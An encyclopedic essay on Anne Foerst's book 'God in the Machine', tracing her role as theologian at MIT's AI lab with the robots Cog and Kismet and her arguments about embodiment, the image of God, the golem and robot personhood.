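# God in the Machine: Anne Foerst on Robots, Human Nature and God

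## The book and how it came to be written

*God in the Machine: What Robots Teach Us About Humanity and God* (2004) is a book by Anne Foerst, a German theologian and Lutheran minister who joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1990s. The book draws on her experience there as theological adviser to the engineers building two robots, Cog and Kismet. Foerst argues that anyone who tries to build a humanlike robot learns how complex human beings are, and how far their intelligence depends on having a body and living with other people. She also observes that people who meet such a robot respond as if someone were there. She takes this response as a reason to ask whom we count as a person, and why we have so often refused to count some of our fellow humans.

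When the book came out, Foerst explained in a radio interview, Berkeley Groks' *Deus ex Machina* (2004), why a theologian would approve of such machines. Some people want to build them to play God, and she was not interested in those people. Others want to learn how humans work by trying to copy them and seeing where the copy fails. She called this "in a way a spiritual enterprise", because the harder God's creation is to imitate, the more we admire it. The first half of her case therefore draws on how badly the robots of the time performed. She told the *New York Times* in Dreifus's interview *Do Androids Dream?* (2000) that even the most brilliant of them was "still dumber than an insect". A better robot would weaken that half of the case, though it would make the question about persons more urgent.

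### From Bonn to the robot laboratory

Foerst had trained in both computer science and theology. The Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Professor Anne Foerst*, lists degrees in computer science and philosophy from the University of Bonn, a master of divinity from the seminary of the Protestant Church in the Rhineland, and a doctorate in theology from the Ruhr University in Bochum. According to Dreifus, she supported herself through eight years of higher education by repairing computers.

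Foerst told Berkeley Groks that a talk Joseph Weizenbaum gave in Germany inspired her research, and that he invited her to MIT, where he was a professor. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, and became a critic of artificial intelligence (AI) after he saw people bring their personal problems to the program. Foerst thought he hoped she would become a critic too, but she never did, because she found "too much reason" behind the work.

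Foerst owed her place among the robot builders to Rodney Brooks, then the laboratory's associate director and later its director. They met in 1993, as she recalled in a *Boston Globe* interview of February 2005 that Glenn (2012) reprinted in *Brainiac Q&A (17)*. She wanted to ask his team what it means to be human, whether God made us in his image, and whether a robot can be human. Brooks decided that the questions might help the work and invited her to join. She seems to have started a little later, in 1994 or 1995. She told Berkeley Groks that Cog was about a year old when she arrived, and Religion News Service (1999) reported that she had by then spent four years at the laboratory.

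Foerst gave Dreifus two reasons why a robot laboratory might need a theologian. The first was that engineers who model a machine on humans have to make assumptions about humans, and theologians have long studied what it means to be human. The second was that a robot raises moral questions once it gets people to treat it as a person. The group often discussed how far a robot would have to develop before it would be wrong for its builders to switch it off.

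Religion News Service called Foerst the laboratory's gadfly. She complained that some computer scientists talked of copying the contents of their brains into a machine to live forever, without noticing that they were making "faith statements". She did not deny that such copying might one day be possible, but she objected to people mistaking a religious hope for science. Brooks, who described himself as a "strong atheist", was relaxed about this. He was already wondering where the boundary between person and machine would lie once people carried silicon implants, and he said that having Foerst around was his "little attempt at getting some consciousness up" about such issues.

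### Classical and embodied AI

Brooks was open to her questions because his group had changed its view of intelligence. In *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God*, Foerst (1998) described the change as a break between two approaches, and most of what she says about robots depends on it.

Classical AI, the earlier approach, treats intelligence as abstract reasoning that needs no particular body. Its researchers picked tasks they believed required intelligence, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and built each ability in isolation, encoding as much information in the machine as they could. Religion News Service gave the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which worked from vast amounts of data and complex rules for making decisions. Foerst adopted the feminist criticism that the field's founders considered a machine smart if it could prove a theorem because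 they were male mathematicians, whereas other people, especially women, might have put social skills first. She also objected that classical programs often tried to simulate an adult mind and left out the development that produces one.

Embodied AI, the approach that Brooks led at MIT, starts from the claim that intelligence emerges only in bodies and is shaped by them. An ant and a horse have different bodies and surroundings, so they have developed different abilities. By the same reasoning, a machine with humanlike intelligence would need a humanlike body. An embodied machine keeps sensing its surroundings as it acts on them, so it relies less on a stored description that might be out of date. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model". The machine has no central unit running it, and its behaviour emerges from many small processors that each handle something simple. The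 builders start with the skills a baby learns first, which are eye contact, grasping and taking turns. They give the robot a human shape partly so that people will want to interact with it and so teach it. On this view, chess is a by-product of an intelligence that evolved for survival, and the ability to form relationships is much closer to its core.

That last point connected Brooks's work to Foerst's theology. She told Berkeley Groks that the Bible too defines humans by their capacity for relationships, with God and then with one another, and so she "felt very much at home" in Brooks's group. She was therefore not a neutral historian of the field, and practitioners of classical AI might not accept her description of it. *The Robot as Person*, DeBaets's (2012) dissertation on theology and humanoid robots, gives much the same account from outside MIT. DeBaets writes that early researchers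 reserved the word "intelligence" for what they themselves found hard, while walking, talking and relating to other people, which most two-year-olds can do, turned out to be among the most intractable problems in robotics. However, her source for the newer approach is a book by Brooks, so her account is not fully independent of Foerst's.

### "God and Computers" and its opponents

In 1997 Foerst brought her questions from the laboratory into the curriculum through "God and Computers", a dialogue project between MIT, Harvard Divinity School and the Boston Theological Institute. Its most visible parts were a course for credit and a series of public lectures. MIT News' *New 'God and Computers' lectures, course at MIT this fall* describes the course, number 6.915 in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. It was meant for engineers, and its six-page syllabus ranged from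 Aristotle to Isaac Asimov and included Brooks and the Protestant theologian Paul Tillich. The course proposal had won a Templeton Award as one of the hundred best in the world for university courses on religion and science.

Foerst (1997) sent out the programme of ten lectures in *11.0272 lecture series*, and it does not read like an attempt to convert people. The head of the department, Paul Penfield, opened with "God, the Scientist". Brooks spoke on "Artificial Humanity", the inventor Ray Kurzweil on "The Age of Spiritual Machines", and Bijoy Misra, who taught computer science at Harvard's extension school, on the Indian thinker Shankara and cognitive science. The speakers included atheists, Buddhists and Jews as well as Christians.

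The proposal nevertheless set off an e-mail "flame war" at MIT, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Reassessing The Role* reported the following summer. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory, wrote that the course was likely an "evangelical enterprise". Some students called it unscientific, and others thought it favored "Judeo-Christian views". J. Ryan Bender, a sophomore in computer science, wrote in the student newspaper that the course was an insult to MIT, "one of the last bastions of rational thought".

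Minsky e-mailed a more considered objection to Religion News Service. He wrote that even seeming to take the subject seriously gives the impression that his scientific community counts it as "a respectable contender" alongside real theories, and he suspected that this was bad for young students, as creationism was. The variety of the speakers doesn't answer this objection, because he was worried about what MIT lends its name to. Foerst had also given him some grounds for it, since her stated aim went beyond a neutral survey of assumptions, though it fell well short of evangelism. She had told MIT News that she hoped scientists would leave the lectures thinking that AI's answers to existential questions were limited and that religion "might be equally valid to look at".

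Brooks drew on his own life to defend Foerst. He told Religion News Service that, scientifically, his children were "bags of skin full of molecules interacting", yet he loved them and did not treat them that way. He managed to live on two levels and supposed that religious scientists did the same. His reply shows how a scientist can hold a faith without contradiction. It does not settle whether that faith belongs in an engineering course, and on that question Brooks and Minsky did not address each other's arguments.

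Foerst remembered the episode as "a real war". She told Berkeley Groks that for at least a year, heads turned toward her whenever someone mentioned evolution. Her colleagues could not imagine a theologian who had no trouble with it. She came from German academic theology and had not encountered a conflict between theology and evolution before she moved to the United States. Opponents tried to portray her as "psychologically deluded" and said she would destroy MIT's objectivity. She came to think they preferred an irrational Christianity because it was easier to discard, and looking back, she found it funny how religious they were in rejecting religion. One chapter of *God in the Machine* covers the dispute at MIT, and a Goodreads reviewer was struck by how many of the objectors, by Foerst's account, had never looked at the syllabus.

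The published remarks of Minsky and Bender confirm that there was a quarrel over the course, but the evidence for the personal attacks is mainly Foerst's own account. She also said that she had "tons of supporters", and the outcome suggests that their support mattered. The course went ahead, The Christian Science Monitor reported plans for a sequel, and in 1999 the forum was preparing to host Donald Knuth, one of the best-known living computer scientists, for a series of lectures on his faith.

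Foerst also met suspicion at Harvard Divinity School, where she held a second post in the Center for the Studies of Values in Public Life. Montgomery (2006), in a review headed *God in the Machine*, relates from the book that people at the divinity school were against technology and thought her attempt to combine theology with AI unnecessary. Foerst herself had told Religion News Service that Minsky was right to be suspicious, because some theologians reacted to robots with fear, fell back on the image of God, would not even consider the questions and were "stuck in the myth of human specialness".

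Opinion at Harvard was also divided. Harvey Cox, a well-known professor at the divinity school, debated with Brooks in public whether humanoids could be spiritual. According to Mirror of Nature's notes on the event, *Can Humanoids Be Spiritual?*, Cox thanked Brooks for a conversation that had also included their students. Foerst also had a precedent in Tillich, who, she recalls in *Artificial Intelligence* (1996), gave well-received lectures at MIT during his Harvard years. There she borrows his phrase "walking the boundary" for her own position between the two camps. She also adapts the title of his book *The Courage to Be*, writing on her faculty page, *Dr. Foerst*, that being a theologian in an AI laboratory takes "the courage to doubt".

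### The published book

Foerst first planned a more academic work. While she was still a postdoctoral fellow, Bates College announced a lecture by her as the author of a forthcoming MIT Press book, *God and Computers: Myths of Artificial Intelligence and Their Epistemological Implications*. It is unclear how much of that project went into *God in the Machine*, but the later book's title and publisher were suited to a different readership. Dutton, a trade house in New York, published it with a first printing of 17,500 copies, according to AbeBooks. By then Foerst had moved to St. Bonaventure University in upstate New York as visiting professor of theology and computer science, and she continued "God and Computers" there. She stayed, and by 2024 she chaired the computer science department, according to *AI fact vs. fiction vs. the future* (Barreto, 2024).

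A library catalogue lists Foerst's book at x + 212 pages, with illustrations, an index and a bibliography that starts on page 191. The book is dated 2004, and Goodreads gives the publication date as 16 December. Foerst told Berkeley Groks in an interview dated 22 December that it was in stores "as of today", while the trade magazine Publishers Weekly listed it for January.

The book is part memoir and part theology for general readers. Foerst describes her own and other people's encounters with the robots and draws the theology from them. In one story, which Glenn retells, she brings Cox to the laboratory in the fall of 1995. The robot Cog follows him with its eyes, he reaches out and shakes its hand, and the theologians and scientists in the room gasp. The book also uses older material, especially the Jewish tradition of the golem, an artificial human that its maker forms from clay.

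Publishers Weekly's review, *God in the Machine*, sorts Foerst's thoughts on AI and theology into two themes. The first is embodiment, where she connects what the Bible says about humans with AI's turn in the 1990s from abstract computation toward simple systems with bodies. The second is the flexibility of personhood, where she draws on audiences' reactions to Cog and Kismet and on two ideas from Tillich: sin, by which he means our estrangement from God, from one another and from ourselves, and justification, God's acceptance of people as they are. Foerst returns to the second theme on the final page, which Montgomery quotes, writing that because humans are communal and bond with things that are not human, their stories "will necessarily include some nonhuman critters".

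## The robot Cog and the image of God

Cog was the older of the two robots in *God in the Machine*, and Foerst used it to work out how building a humanlike machine relates to the Bible. She made most of the argument in two journal papers in 1998. In the later book, she put it more simply and added the golem. The robot's name plays on "cognition" and the cog in a machine, according to MIT CSAIL's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and its builders tried to always call it "it".

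### A body without a central controller

Cog had roughly the shape of a large man from the waist up, with a head, neck, torso and two arms. Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998), in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, report that it had twenty-one degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints could move. It could see and hear, and it had a sense of balance and of where its limbs were. It never had legs. Matthew Williamson, a graduate student on the team, explains in MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot* that getting legs to stand would have taken all their time, and that infants do plenty of interesting things before they can walk.

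Many processors shared control of Cog's body. In her paper of March 1998, Foerst writes that each joint had its own slow processor, which dealt only with that joint. Faster boards ran the more complex behaviour, and each could exchange signals with up to eight others. The software had the same layout, so the engineers could add a new behaviour without disturbing the rest. Foerst reports that the team chose slow processors on principle, because neurons are slow too and the brain makes up for it with its connections. But according to Control Engineering's *MIT's Bouncing Baby Robot?*, the team replaced the original network of 16 MHz microcontrollers with industrial PCs running at 200 MHz, although small processors still controlled the joints.

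Cog's arms show most clearly how a body can move sensibly without central control. A separate oscillator drove each joint, producing a rhythm and adjusting it to feedback from that joint. The oscillators exchanged no signals. When Cog held a Slinky between its hands, the coil transmitted each arm's pull to the other, and the arms fell into step. Without it, they moved independently.

Brooks and his colleagues believed that people have no central controller either. One of their examples was a patient whose surgeons had separated the two hemispheres of the brain. Experimenters showed a snow scene to one hemisphere and a chicken's leg to the other. The patient picked out a shovel to go with the snow, but the hemisphere that controls speech had not seen the snow, so the patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

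Cog was meant to learn as a baby does, with each skill preparing the next. It first learned to flick its eyes so that an object landed in the centre of its view. It then used what it had learned about eye movements to learn to point its arm at something it saw. It learned this by trial and error, and when the team fitted a new head with quite different mechanics, the same software learned the eye movements again. Cog could also find a face at the edge of its vision, turn toward it and locate the eyes, and it nodded or shook its head when the person in front of it did. The team also got Cog to grasp, but demonstrated turn taking on Kismet.

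Cog's builders wanted both a flexible, dexterous robot that could act on its own and a model for studying how humans develop after birth.

### What Cog achieved and what Foerst expected

Cog later made modest advances, which Brooks (2005) lists by year in *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues*, his final report to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Cog learned to tell its own arm from other moving things by moving the arm and watching for what moved in sync. When it could not make out an object against a cluttered background, it swept its arm through the scene, which revealed the outline of anything it hit. By 2004 a person could introduce an object to Cog by waving it about, and the robot could play a drum or a tambourine.

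General accounts of the project say that development had ended by 2003, but Brooks's report describes new work on Cog between July 2003 and July 2004. By then Cog was one of seven machines in use, and attention had largely moved to its successors. It is now in the MIT Museum. Cog never became the dexterous, general-purpose robot that was the project's first aim. Toward the second aim, the team borrowed a great deal from research on infants, but the results in the report are about robots.

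Two responses to Foerst's March paper appeared in the same journal, Gerhart and Russell's *Cog Is to Us as We Are to God* and Reich's *Cog and God*. Foerst read both as saying she was too optimistic about the robot. In *Embodied AI, Creation, and Cog*, Foerst (1998) replied that she did not think Cog would succeed. Brooks's insect robots were among the best anyone had built, but they still fell short of real insects, and a human being is far more complex than an insect. She still thought Cog showed "much more promise than any other AI project ever".

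She also refused to use her own prediction as an argument against the project. Critics of AI often named something that machines could never do, then retreated when a machine did it, and a theology that depended on the next such limit would have to keep retreating too. Among these critics she cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who followed *What Computers Can't Do* with *What Computers Still Can't Do*, and the commentators who thought less of chess after Deep Blue beat the world champion.

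Foerst was not entirely consistent about this, because in March she had counted "the likelihood of its failure" among the reasons for new respect for human beings. Her account of the image of God does not depend on the robot failing.

### The handshake

Harvey Cox's handshake with Cog in the autumn of 1995 suggests how little the robot had to do to unsettle people. According to Glenn, Cog was seven feet tall, but in the story it only followed Cox with its eyes.

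The scientists in the room gasped as well as the theologians, even though they presumably had a fair idea of what was going on inside the machine. Foerst had noticed similar reactions in other visitors, and she tried to explain them in her March 1998 paper. Even people who liked the project felt uncomfortable when Cog made eye contact or grasped something. She thought one reason was that we expect machines to be obedient and inflexible. The other was that very little seems to separate us from the robot during the encounter, so we become aware of our own machinery and feel less special.

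Foerst therefore treats the reaction as evidence about people. She asks why humans have always dreamed of building a copy of themselves, and why the copy so often turns on its maker in their stories. She adds in a note that she had not yet found such a story in which the creator was a woman. Her evidence for the unease is informal, consisting of what she saw among visitors and audiences and Sherry Turkle's studies of how people respond to computers. This shows that such reactions occur, but not how common they are.

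Brooks told MIT News (1994) that he would know the project had succeeded when his graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. That test measures Cog by its effect on people, and a fairly simple machine might pass it.

### Are humans machines?

Foerst's theological argument begins with the fear of being a machine. The Cog team hoped to learn about humans from a robot, and Foerst points out in the March 1998 paper that this makes sense only if humans and robots differ only in degree. The project therefore assumes that humans work entirely by mechanical laws and that an engineer could in principle rebuild a human. The builders extended this even to consciousness, which they called an illusion that arises in a sufficiently complex brain. They thought a sufficiently complex Cog might develop the same illusion.

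She did not object to the assumption. Talking about the book in 2004, she told Berkeley Groks that scientists always start from assumptions and see how far they get with them. But she criticized scientists who go on to say that we are "nothing but machines", because they turn a practical assumption into a statement about the world. The conclusion does not follow, since someone who looks only for mechanisms will find only mechanisms, whether or not there is anything else to find.

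It is a good point, but it has limits. Scientists often come to believe an assumption because it keeps working, and Foerst had conceded in 1998 that success with Cog might support the view that we are nothing but machines. She can fairly say that nobody has justified that conclusion yet, but she can't rule out that some results could support it.

She was just as critical of her own side. Religious people who try to prove that humans are more than machines can't do it, she told Berkeley Groks, because there is "absolutely no evidence of something like a soul". Since neither side could prove its case, she looked for a way to stop them from arguing about proof.

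### The symbolic approach

In the 1998 papers, Foerst calls her solution the symbolic approach. She begins with a standard list of four ways religion and science can relate. They can conflict, cover separate subjects, or contribute to a single picture of the world, or religion can supply the trust in an orderly universe that scientists need before they start. She argues that all four assume there is one objective world that people can describe, and she calls this the Cartesian approach, after Descartes. Under that assumption, people must either reconcile Genesis with the Big Bang or reject one of them.

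Under the symbolic approach, both are stories that people tell to make sense of their lives, and they need not add up to one description. Foerst illustrates this with two well-known drawings. The first can be seen as either a vase or two faces, and anyone who mentions only the vase has left something out. Someone who believes in a single objective description could accept that. The second drawing, the Kanizsa triangle, is harder for such a person to accept. It consists of three incomplete circles, placed so that the viewer sees a triangle between them that nobody drew. No measurement will find the triangle, yet for the viewer it is as real as the circles, and there is no use arguing about it with someone who does not see it.

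Foerst may concede more with the triangle than she intended. A psychologist can explain why people see it without supposing that it is there, and many atheists say the same about God. In her September reply she insisted that she did believe in a reality independent of us, but denied that anyone could describe it in an objective and universally acceptable way. In her view, people commit themselves to the description that best fits their experience and answers their deepest questions, and so join others who have made the same commitment. She thought this was as true of the Cog team as of Christians.

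Foerst also granted that her sketch was superficial and that she had written it to open a conversation with the roboticists, not to found a new theory of knowledge. Her most important admission was that the image of God and the AI view of humans exclude each other if taken as fact, so people can hold both views only as long as nobody insists that either one is fact.

In 2004 Foerst told Berkeley Groks that different stories about humans can all be true without being coherent, because we need them in different contexts. Someone who wants to know how a drug works, or how to perform an operation, has to look at the body's mechanisms, and the idea that humans are more than machines gets in the way. But opposing genocide requires assuming that humans *are* more than machines, because otherwise there would be no reason to protect them. Her example was Brooks, who had one view of humans at work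 and another at home. She said that people who cannot stand such a discrepancy "become religious" when they try to prove that their assumption is correct.

The medical half of the contrast is persuasive, but the half about genocide is less so, because a philosopher who thinks that humans are machines can still hold that it is wrong to make them suffer. Foerst would need to show that this reason is too weak, perhaps because it has little to do with a person's dignity. Brooks's example doesn't show whether his love for his children needs the religious story.

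### The image of God as a promise

Foerst sets the story of the image of God beside the mechanical one, and her reading of it also comes from the March 1998 paper. In Genesis 1 God makes humans in his image, and Genesis 9 gives this as the reason no one may shed human blood. Neither passage explains what the image is. The church fathers found it in the highest part of a person, the seat of reason, freedom and love, and many later theologians also identified it with some human ability or feature. If the image is an ability such as reason, a machine that reasons threatens the doctrine.

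Foerst turns instead to Martin Luther, for whom the image of God expresses God's relationship with humans. She reads it as God's promise to begin and maintain that relationship. Following the theologian Oswald Bayer, she calls the promise a performative, J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that brings about what it speaks of. Saying "I promise you" makes a promise rather than reporting one that already existed, and it creates a new relationship between the two people.

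Foerst understands the image of God as a promise from God, so the doctrine does not depend on a description of humans that could prove false or a list of unique abilities that could get shorter. Only God could break the promise, and nothing Cog does or fails to do bears on whether God keeps it. Even a robot that could reason, grieve and tell jokes would not affect the doctrine. This is why Foerst could take the project's ambitions seriously without feeling that her faith was at stake.

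However, the argument gives an unbeliever no reason to accept it. A promise needs someone to make it, and Foerst acknowledges that no evidence for God is available from outside the relationship. She also writes that the promise is ineffective in a listener who has no faith. That is awkward for a doctrine meant to support "every person's value and dignity", because it seems to leave out her atheist colleagues. In September she dealt with this by separating the promise from the response. God's commitment holds for everyone, and human commitment establishes the relationship. A believer can therefore regard the roboticists as fellow images of God, and must not force them to agree.

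Foerst also concludes that the image of God does not distinguish humans qualitatively from animals and "for that reason cannot distinguish us qualitatively from machines", which many Christians would find surprising. A few pages earlier, she follows Luther in saying that the image does distinguish us from animals. The two statements are compatible if the distinction lies in what God has said to humans rather than in what humans are like. For example, two strangers may have exactly the same abilities even though only one of them has been promised something.

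Foerst therefore reads the command to rule over the animals as a responsibility to look after them. She notes that Genesis gives the image of God to man and woman together, which she takes to mean that people need one another to be fully human.

### The golem and the reasons for building

At the end of the March paper, Foerst responds to the charge that building a humanoid is an attempt to be like God. She answers that people can also credit the robot to "our God-given imagination and courage" in making new things. The paper does not mention the golem, but in the book Foerst uses it to make this part of the argument. Montgomery, who disliked much else in the book, thought the golem section was the strongest.

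According to Montgomery, Foerst draws on Jewish writings from the 13th and 16th centuries, in which the golem is a helpful servant that can get out of hand if its maker's intention is not pure and directed to the worship of God. Humans are "created creators", and what they make will share in the sin and ambiguity of their lives. Foerst told Berkeley Groks that building a golem is a prayer. On this view, a maker who copies God's work comes to admire it more, as she thought the robot builders did. She added that several leading early AI researchers came from this tradition and saw the golem builders as their ancestors.

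The tradition is older and more scattered than this summary suggests. The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* traces it to a few lines in the Talmud, in which a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague. The colleague finds that the man cannot speak and tells him to return to dust. Medieval mystics developed rituals in which the maker recited combinations of Hebrew letters, including those of God's name, over a figure of earth. These rituals fit Foerst's idea of building as prayer quite well. But the danger of losing control comes up only rarely in the early modern stories, and is well known largely because of twentieth-century plays and films. The best-known version, in which Rabbi Loew of Prague makes a golem to protect the ghetto, goes back to a 1909 literary forgery.

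Foerst's use of the golem also shows a change in her approach. In September 1998 she had declined to compare God's making of humans with our making of Cog. She found the comparison fruitful, but it assumes that God exists, and she was trying to talk to researchers who did not believe that. She could use it in the book, which was for general readers. She told Glenn that, according to a biblical tradition, God built us in much the same way as we now build social robots, and she cited a verse of Psalm 139 that contains the word "golem".

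Foerst finds both of the motives she gives for building robots, the wish to play God and the wish to learn who we are, in the golem stories. She separates them by the builder's intention, which is easier to judge in a lone rabbi than in a laboratory with sponsors. Her contrast also leaves out a more ordinary motive, the wish for a useful servant, although the golem itself was a servant. The military helped pay for Cog, and Brooks told DARPA that he aimed to make commanding a robot as natural as commanding professional soldiers. The first task he proposed was to show a robot how to open the gas tank of a captured enemy vehicle.

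## The robot Kismet and who counts as a person

Foerst's argument about persons rests mostly on Kismet, the younger and much smaller of the two robots. She told Berkeley Groks that Cog's team struggled to make it coordinate its body and that its bulk made people anxious. She also thought Cog did too much on its own. She had long said that humans exist only in relation to others, and she wanted a robot that only reacted to people, to see how far that would go. Cynthia Breazeal, one of Brooks's doctoral students, had the same idea and built Kismet. "From then on, Cog was dead to me," Foerst said. She was exaggerating, since she was still advising both projects in 2000.

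Breazeal had a practical aim. In her doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines* (2000), she argued that people find a sociable humanoid robot natural to communicate with and teach. Foerst was more interested in how the robot affected people.

### Three drives and a face

Kismet was a head, about one and a half times the size of an adult's. Breazeal (2003) reports in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* that it had twenty-one degrees of freedom, the same number as Cog, but that fifteen of them moved the eyelids, eyebrows, lips, ears and other parts of the face. The rest turned the eyes and neck. Kismet had a camera behind each pupil and two more, with a wider view, between the eyes. It had microphones on its ears, but its speech-processing software used a small microphone that the visitor wore.

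Breazeal modelled the robot's motivation on hunger and fatigue in animals. Kismet had three drives, for people, toys and rest. Each was a number that rose until the right stimulus brought it back to a middle range. If nobody came near, the drive for people rose until the robot was "lonely" and began to look for a face. If someone moved too much or came too close to its eyes, the same drive went to the opposite extreme and the robot avoided contact. When the drive for rest passed a threshold, Kismet "slept" until all three drives had recovered. Breazeal put such words in quotation marks and a separate typeface to distinguish the program's processes from the feelings they imitate.

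The emotions worked faster, within seconds. Suppose someone shook a toy right in front of the robot. A small program combined the toy's size, speed and closeness and classed it as a threat. The software then gave the threat three scores between −1250 and +1250: for arousal (how stirring it was), valence (how pleasant) and stance (whether to approach or withdraw). A threatening toy scored 1200, −1000 and −1000. Nine emotion processes, including fear, anger, joy and boredom, competed to respond, and the one with the highest activation won. Breazeal calculated the activation, A, as

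A = E + B + P − δ

Here E measures how well the current scores fit the emotion, and B is a fixed bias that can make the emotion easier to trigger. P keeps an active emotion going, so that the robot does not switch rapidly between states, and δ makes it fade. In an earlier version, Breazeal averaged everything affecting the robot. As a result, a tired Kismet responded almost neutrally to a threatening toy and failed to protect itself.

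The same three scores controlled Kismet's face. The software blended nine stored expressions, so the robot could show anything from a small smile to a broad grin. An expression needed less activation than an action, so Kismet looked frightened before it closed its eyes and turned away. This gave whoever was holding the toy time to back off.

People could read Kismet's face fairly well. Breazeal showed seventeen people, most of them twelve-year-olds, pictures of seven expressions and asked them to choose a word for each from a list of ten. Fear was the hardest to recognize, at 47 percent, and sorrow the easiest, at 83 percent. Random guesses would have been right about 10 percent of the time.

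### How people kept the exchange going

Kismet's software sorted speech by pitch and loudness, without understanding the words, into approval, prohibition, calls for attention, comfort and neutral speech. This approach followed research on how mothers talk to babies. Breazeal (2002), in *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction*, reports that the software classified 82 percent of 371 new utterances correctly. The robot looked happy when praised and sad when scolded.

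Breazeal then asked five women, speaking five languages between them, to praise, scold, comfort and alert Kismet until they felt that it had understood. They watched its face and repeated themselves until its expression changed. One woman paid it a compliment, saw it look sad, said "Oh no" and tried again in a higher, more excited voice until it smiled. Scolding it was harder on them, even though they were only following instructions. When Kismet hung its head, several of the women stopped and told the experimenter that they felt "terrible" or "guilty", and they often apologized to the robot. Sometimes a woman lowered her own head too, the robot's head sank further, and the two went on until both looked dejected. The sample was tiny, and one of the five already knew the robot well.

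Kismet babbled in conversation. Breazeal invited four people to hold a "play" conversation with it and told them that it neither spoke nor understood English. Kismet looked away or leaned back before its turn, and raised its eyebrows or leaned forward to end it. It needed at least half a second of silence before it answered, about twice as long as adults usually leave, so at first it interrupted people or left them waiting. The participants began to use shorter phrases and to wait for Kismet to raise its eyebrows. One participant's first smooth stretch of conversation lasted 13 seconds, and a later one lasted 70.

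When people interacted with Kismet, only the people adapted. Dreifus asked Foerst in 2000 whether Kismet had astonished her, and she replied that it "has not yet learned". Discover also noted that it was not really learning yet. The group's theory was that a machine will acquire social abilities only if people treat it as though it already had them, as parents do with a baby. People readily treated Kismet this way, even though it did not develop in response.

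### Attachment, fear and ELIZA

Foerst reacted the same way. She told Dreifus that robots are "its", but that she could not help thinking of Kismet as a she. When it looked sad, she wanted to cheer it up, while part of her thought it was "just a stupid machine".

When Foerst presented Kismet to non-technical audiences, she found them much more fascinated and much more afraid than they had been with Cog. Kismet was too small and cute to look frightening. She said people were afraid of their own feelings toward it, which they did not want to have for a machine. Foerst welcomed this reaction because she wanted to confront people with the mechanisms of their own social behaviour and show them that they can react "to just about everything".

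Her other example was Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which had no face. It searched for key words in whatever a person typed and turned the sentence into a question. In a conversation Weizenbaum recorded in *Talking Cure*, the user typed that the program was afraid of her, and it asked whether it pleased her to believe so. When she mentioned her father, it asked what else came to mind when she thought of him. Even so, Montgomery retells how Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave until she had finished confiding in it, and how people accused him of violating their privacy when he considered recording the sessions.

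Foerst learned from this how little people need in order to bond with a machine. Weizenbaum drew a different lesson. In a 1966 passage that Confluence quotes, he wrote that ELIZA showed how easy it is to maintain "the illusion of understanding", and that "a certain danger lurks there".

ELIZA supports Foerst's claim about bonding but complicates the rest of her case. If people confide in a program with no body, their affection for Kismet does not show that a machine needs a body to be intelligent. Their affection also reveals little about what is inside the machine. Literary Hub's *How to Pass the Turing Test* quotes Lucy Suchman, who studies how people use machines and met Kismet at MIT in the 1990s, as saying that because computers seem to have some human abilities, "we are inclined to endow them with the rest."

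### Being human and being a person

Foerst did not think that people who bond with a robot mistake it for a human. She told Glenn that being human means needing to take part in telling the stories that make sense of the world and of who we are, while being a person means only having a role in those stories, even a passive one. Babies and people with Alzheimer's disease do not tell their own stories, but we include them in our stories because they play a part in our lives. Humanoid robots can play the same kind of part, so they can be persons although they can't be human. "This suggests that perhaps we ought to think about treating robots right," she said.

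Foerst used the word "story" broadly. She told Berkeley Groks that the brain already creates narratives when it recognizes patterns, and that societies have narratives about how they began and what they mean. Her stress on relationships was less unusual. Since the mid-twentieth century, relationships have become increasingly important in accounts of what it means to be human. Watts and Dorobantu call this change a "relational turn" in *The Relational Turn in Understanding Personhood*.

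Her examples create a problem for her definition of a human. Read strictly, the definition makes a baby a person who is not yet human, and someone with advanced Alzheimer's a person who is no longer human, which Foerst can hardly have meant. The word "needing" may solve the problem, because a baby needs other people's stories to grow up, and a patient who has forgotten her own life needs others to remember it. But Kismet's "needs" were numbers in a program, so this solution also separates the robot from the baby and the patient, whom Foerst had grouped with it.

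Foerst's earlier views were different. In 1999 she suggested to Religion News Service that it might be better to widen the criteria for being *human* to include chimpanzees and some smart robots. In 2000 she told Dreifus that robots would not deserve to count as intrinsically valuable for at least fifty years. *Robot: Child of God*, an essay she published that year and the website KurzweilAI later reprinted, sets two conditions: a robot is a person if it is like us and if humans accept it as one of us. Her example was Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who has friends and a sexual relationship and is afraid of being taken apart. By 2005 she thought a passive role in people's lives was enough for a robot to be a person. Kismet might meet that standard, but it could not have met her two conditions from 2000.

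### Psalm 139, sin and justification

In the essay, Foerst asks under what conditions God would accept a machine as God's child, instead of the usual question of why a machine can never become like us. She thought that if humans owe their value to God's promise, it is arrogant to deny other creatures dignity because of what they lack. She had also asked Religion News Service whether we should baptize robots that look like us, act like us and are aware.

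She found support in Psalm 139, in which the psalmist praises God for forming him before birth. She translated a line of it for Glenn as "You created me as a golem in my mother's womb". English Bibles usually translate the Hebrew word *golem* as something like "unformed substance". She saw in the psalm both a parallel with robot building and a moral, that God knows each of us intimately, in all our imperfection, and loves us anyway.

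Foerst drew on Tillich to explain why people find this so hard to imitate. In her 1996 account, Tillich thought that human life pulls people in opposite directions. They want to be individuals but also to belong, to try new things but also to feel safe in old ones, and to choose freely although they know much is beyond their control. Sin is the failure to live with these tensions, when someone clings to one side and treats it as absolute. The result is estrangement. Tillich kept the word "sin" because "estrangement" sounds like something that only happens to us, and he thought we also bring it about every day.

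God's response is justification, an idea Tillich took from Martin Luther. Foerst describes it as the "Yes!" that God says to every human, without waiting for them to become good. Humans remain estranged, but knowing that God accepts them gives them the courage to live with the tensions instead of fleeing from them.

In 1996 Foerst used these ideas to get theologians and AI researchers to talk to each other. In the book she uses them to support her argument about persons, and her reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Estranged people decide who belongs with them by skin colour, religion or language. They say that someone is "just a Jew or just an African", as she told Religion News Service. If God accepts people without a test, nobody else has the authority to set one.

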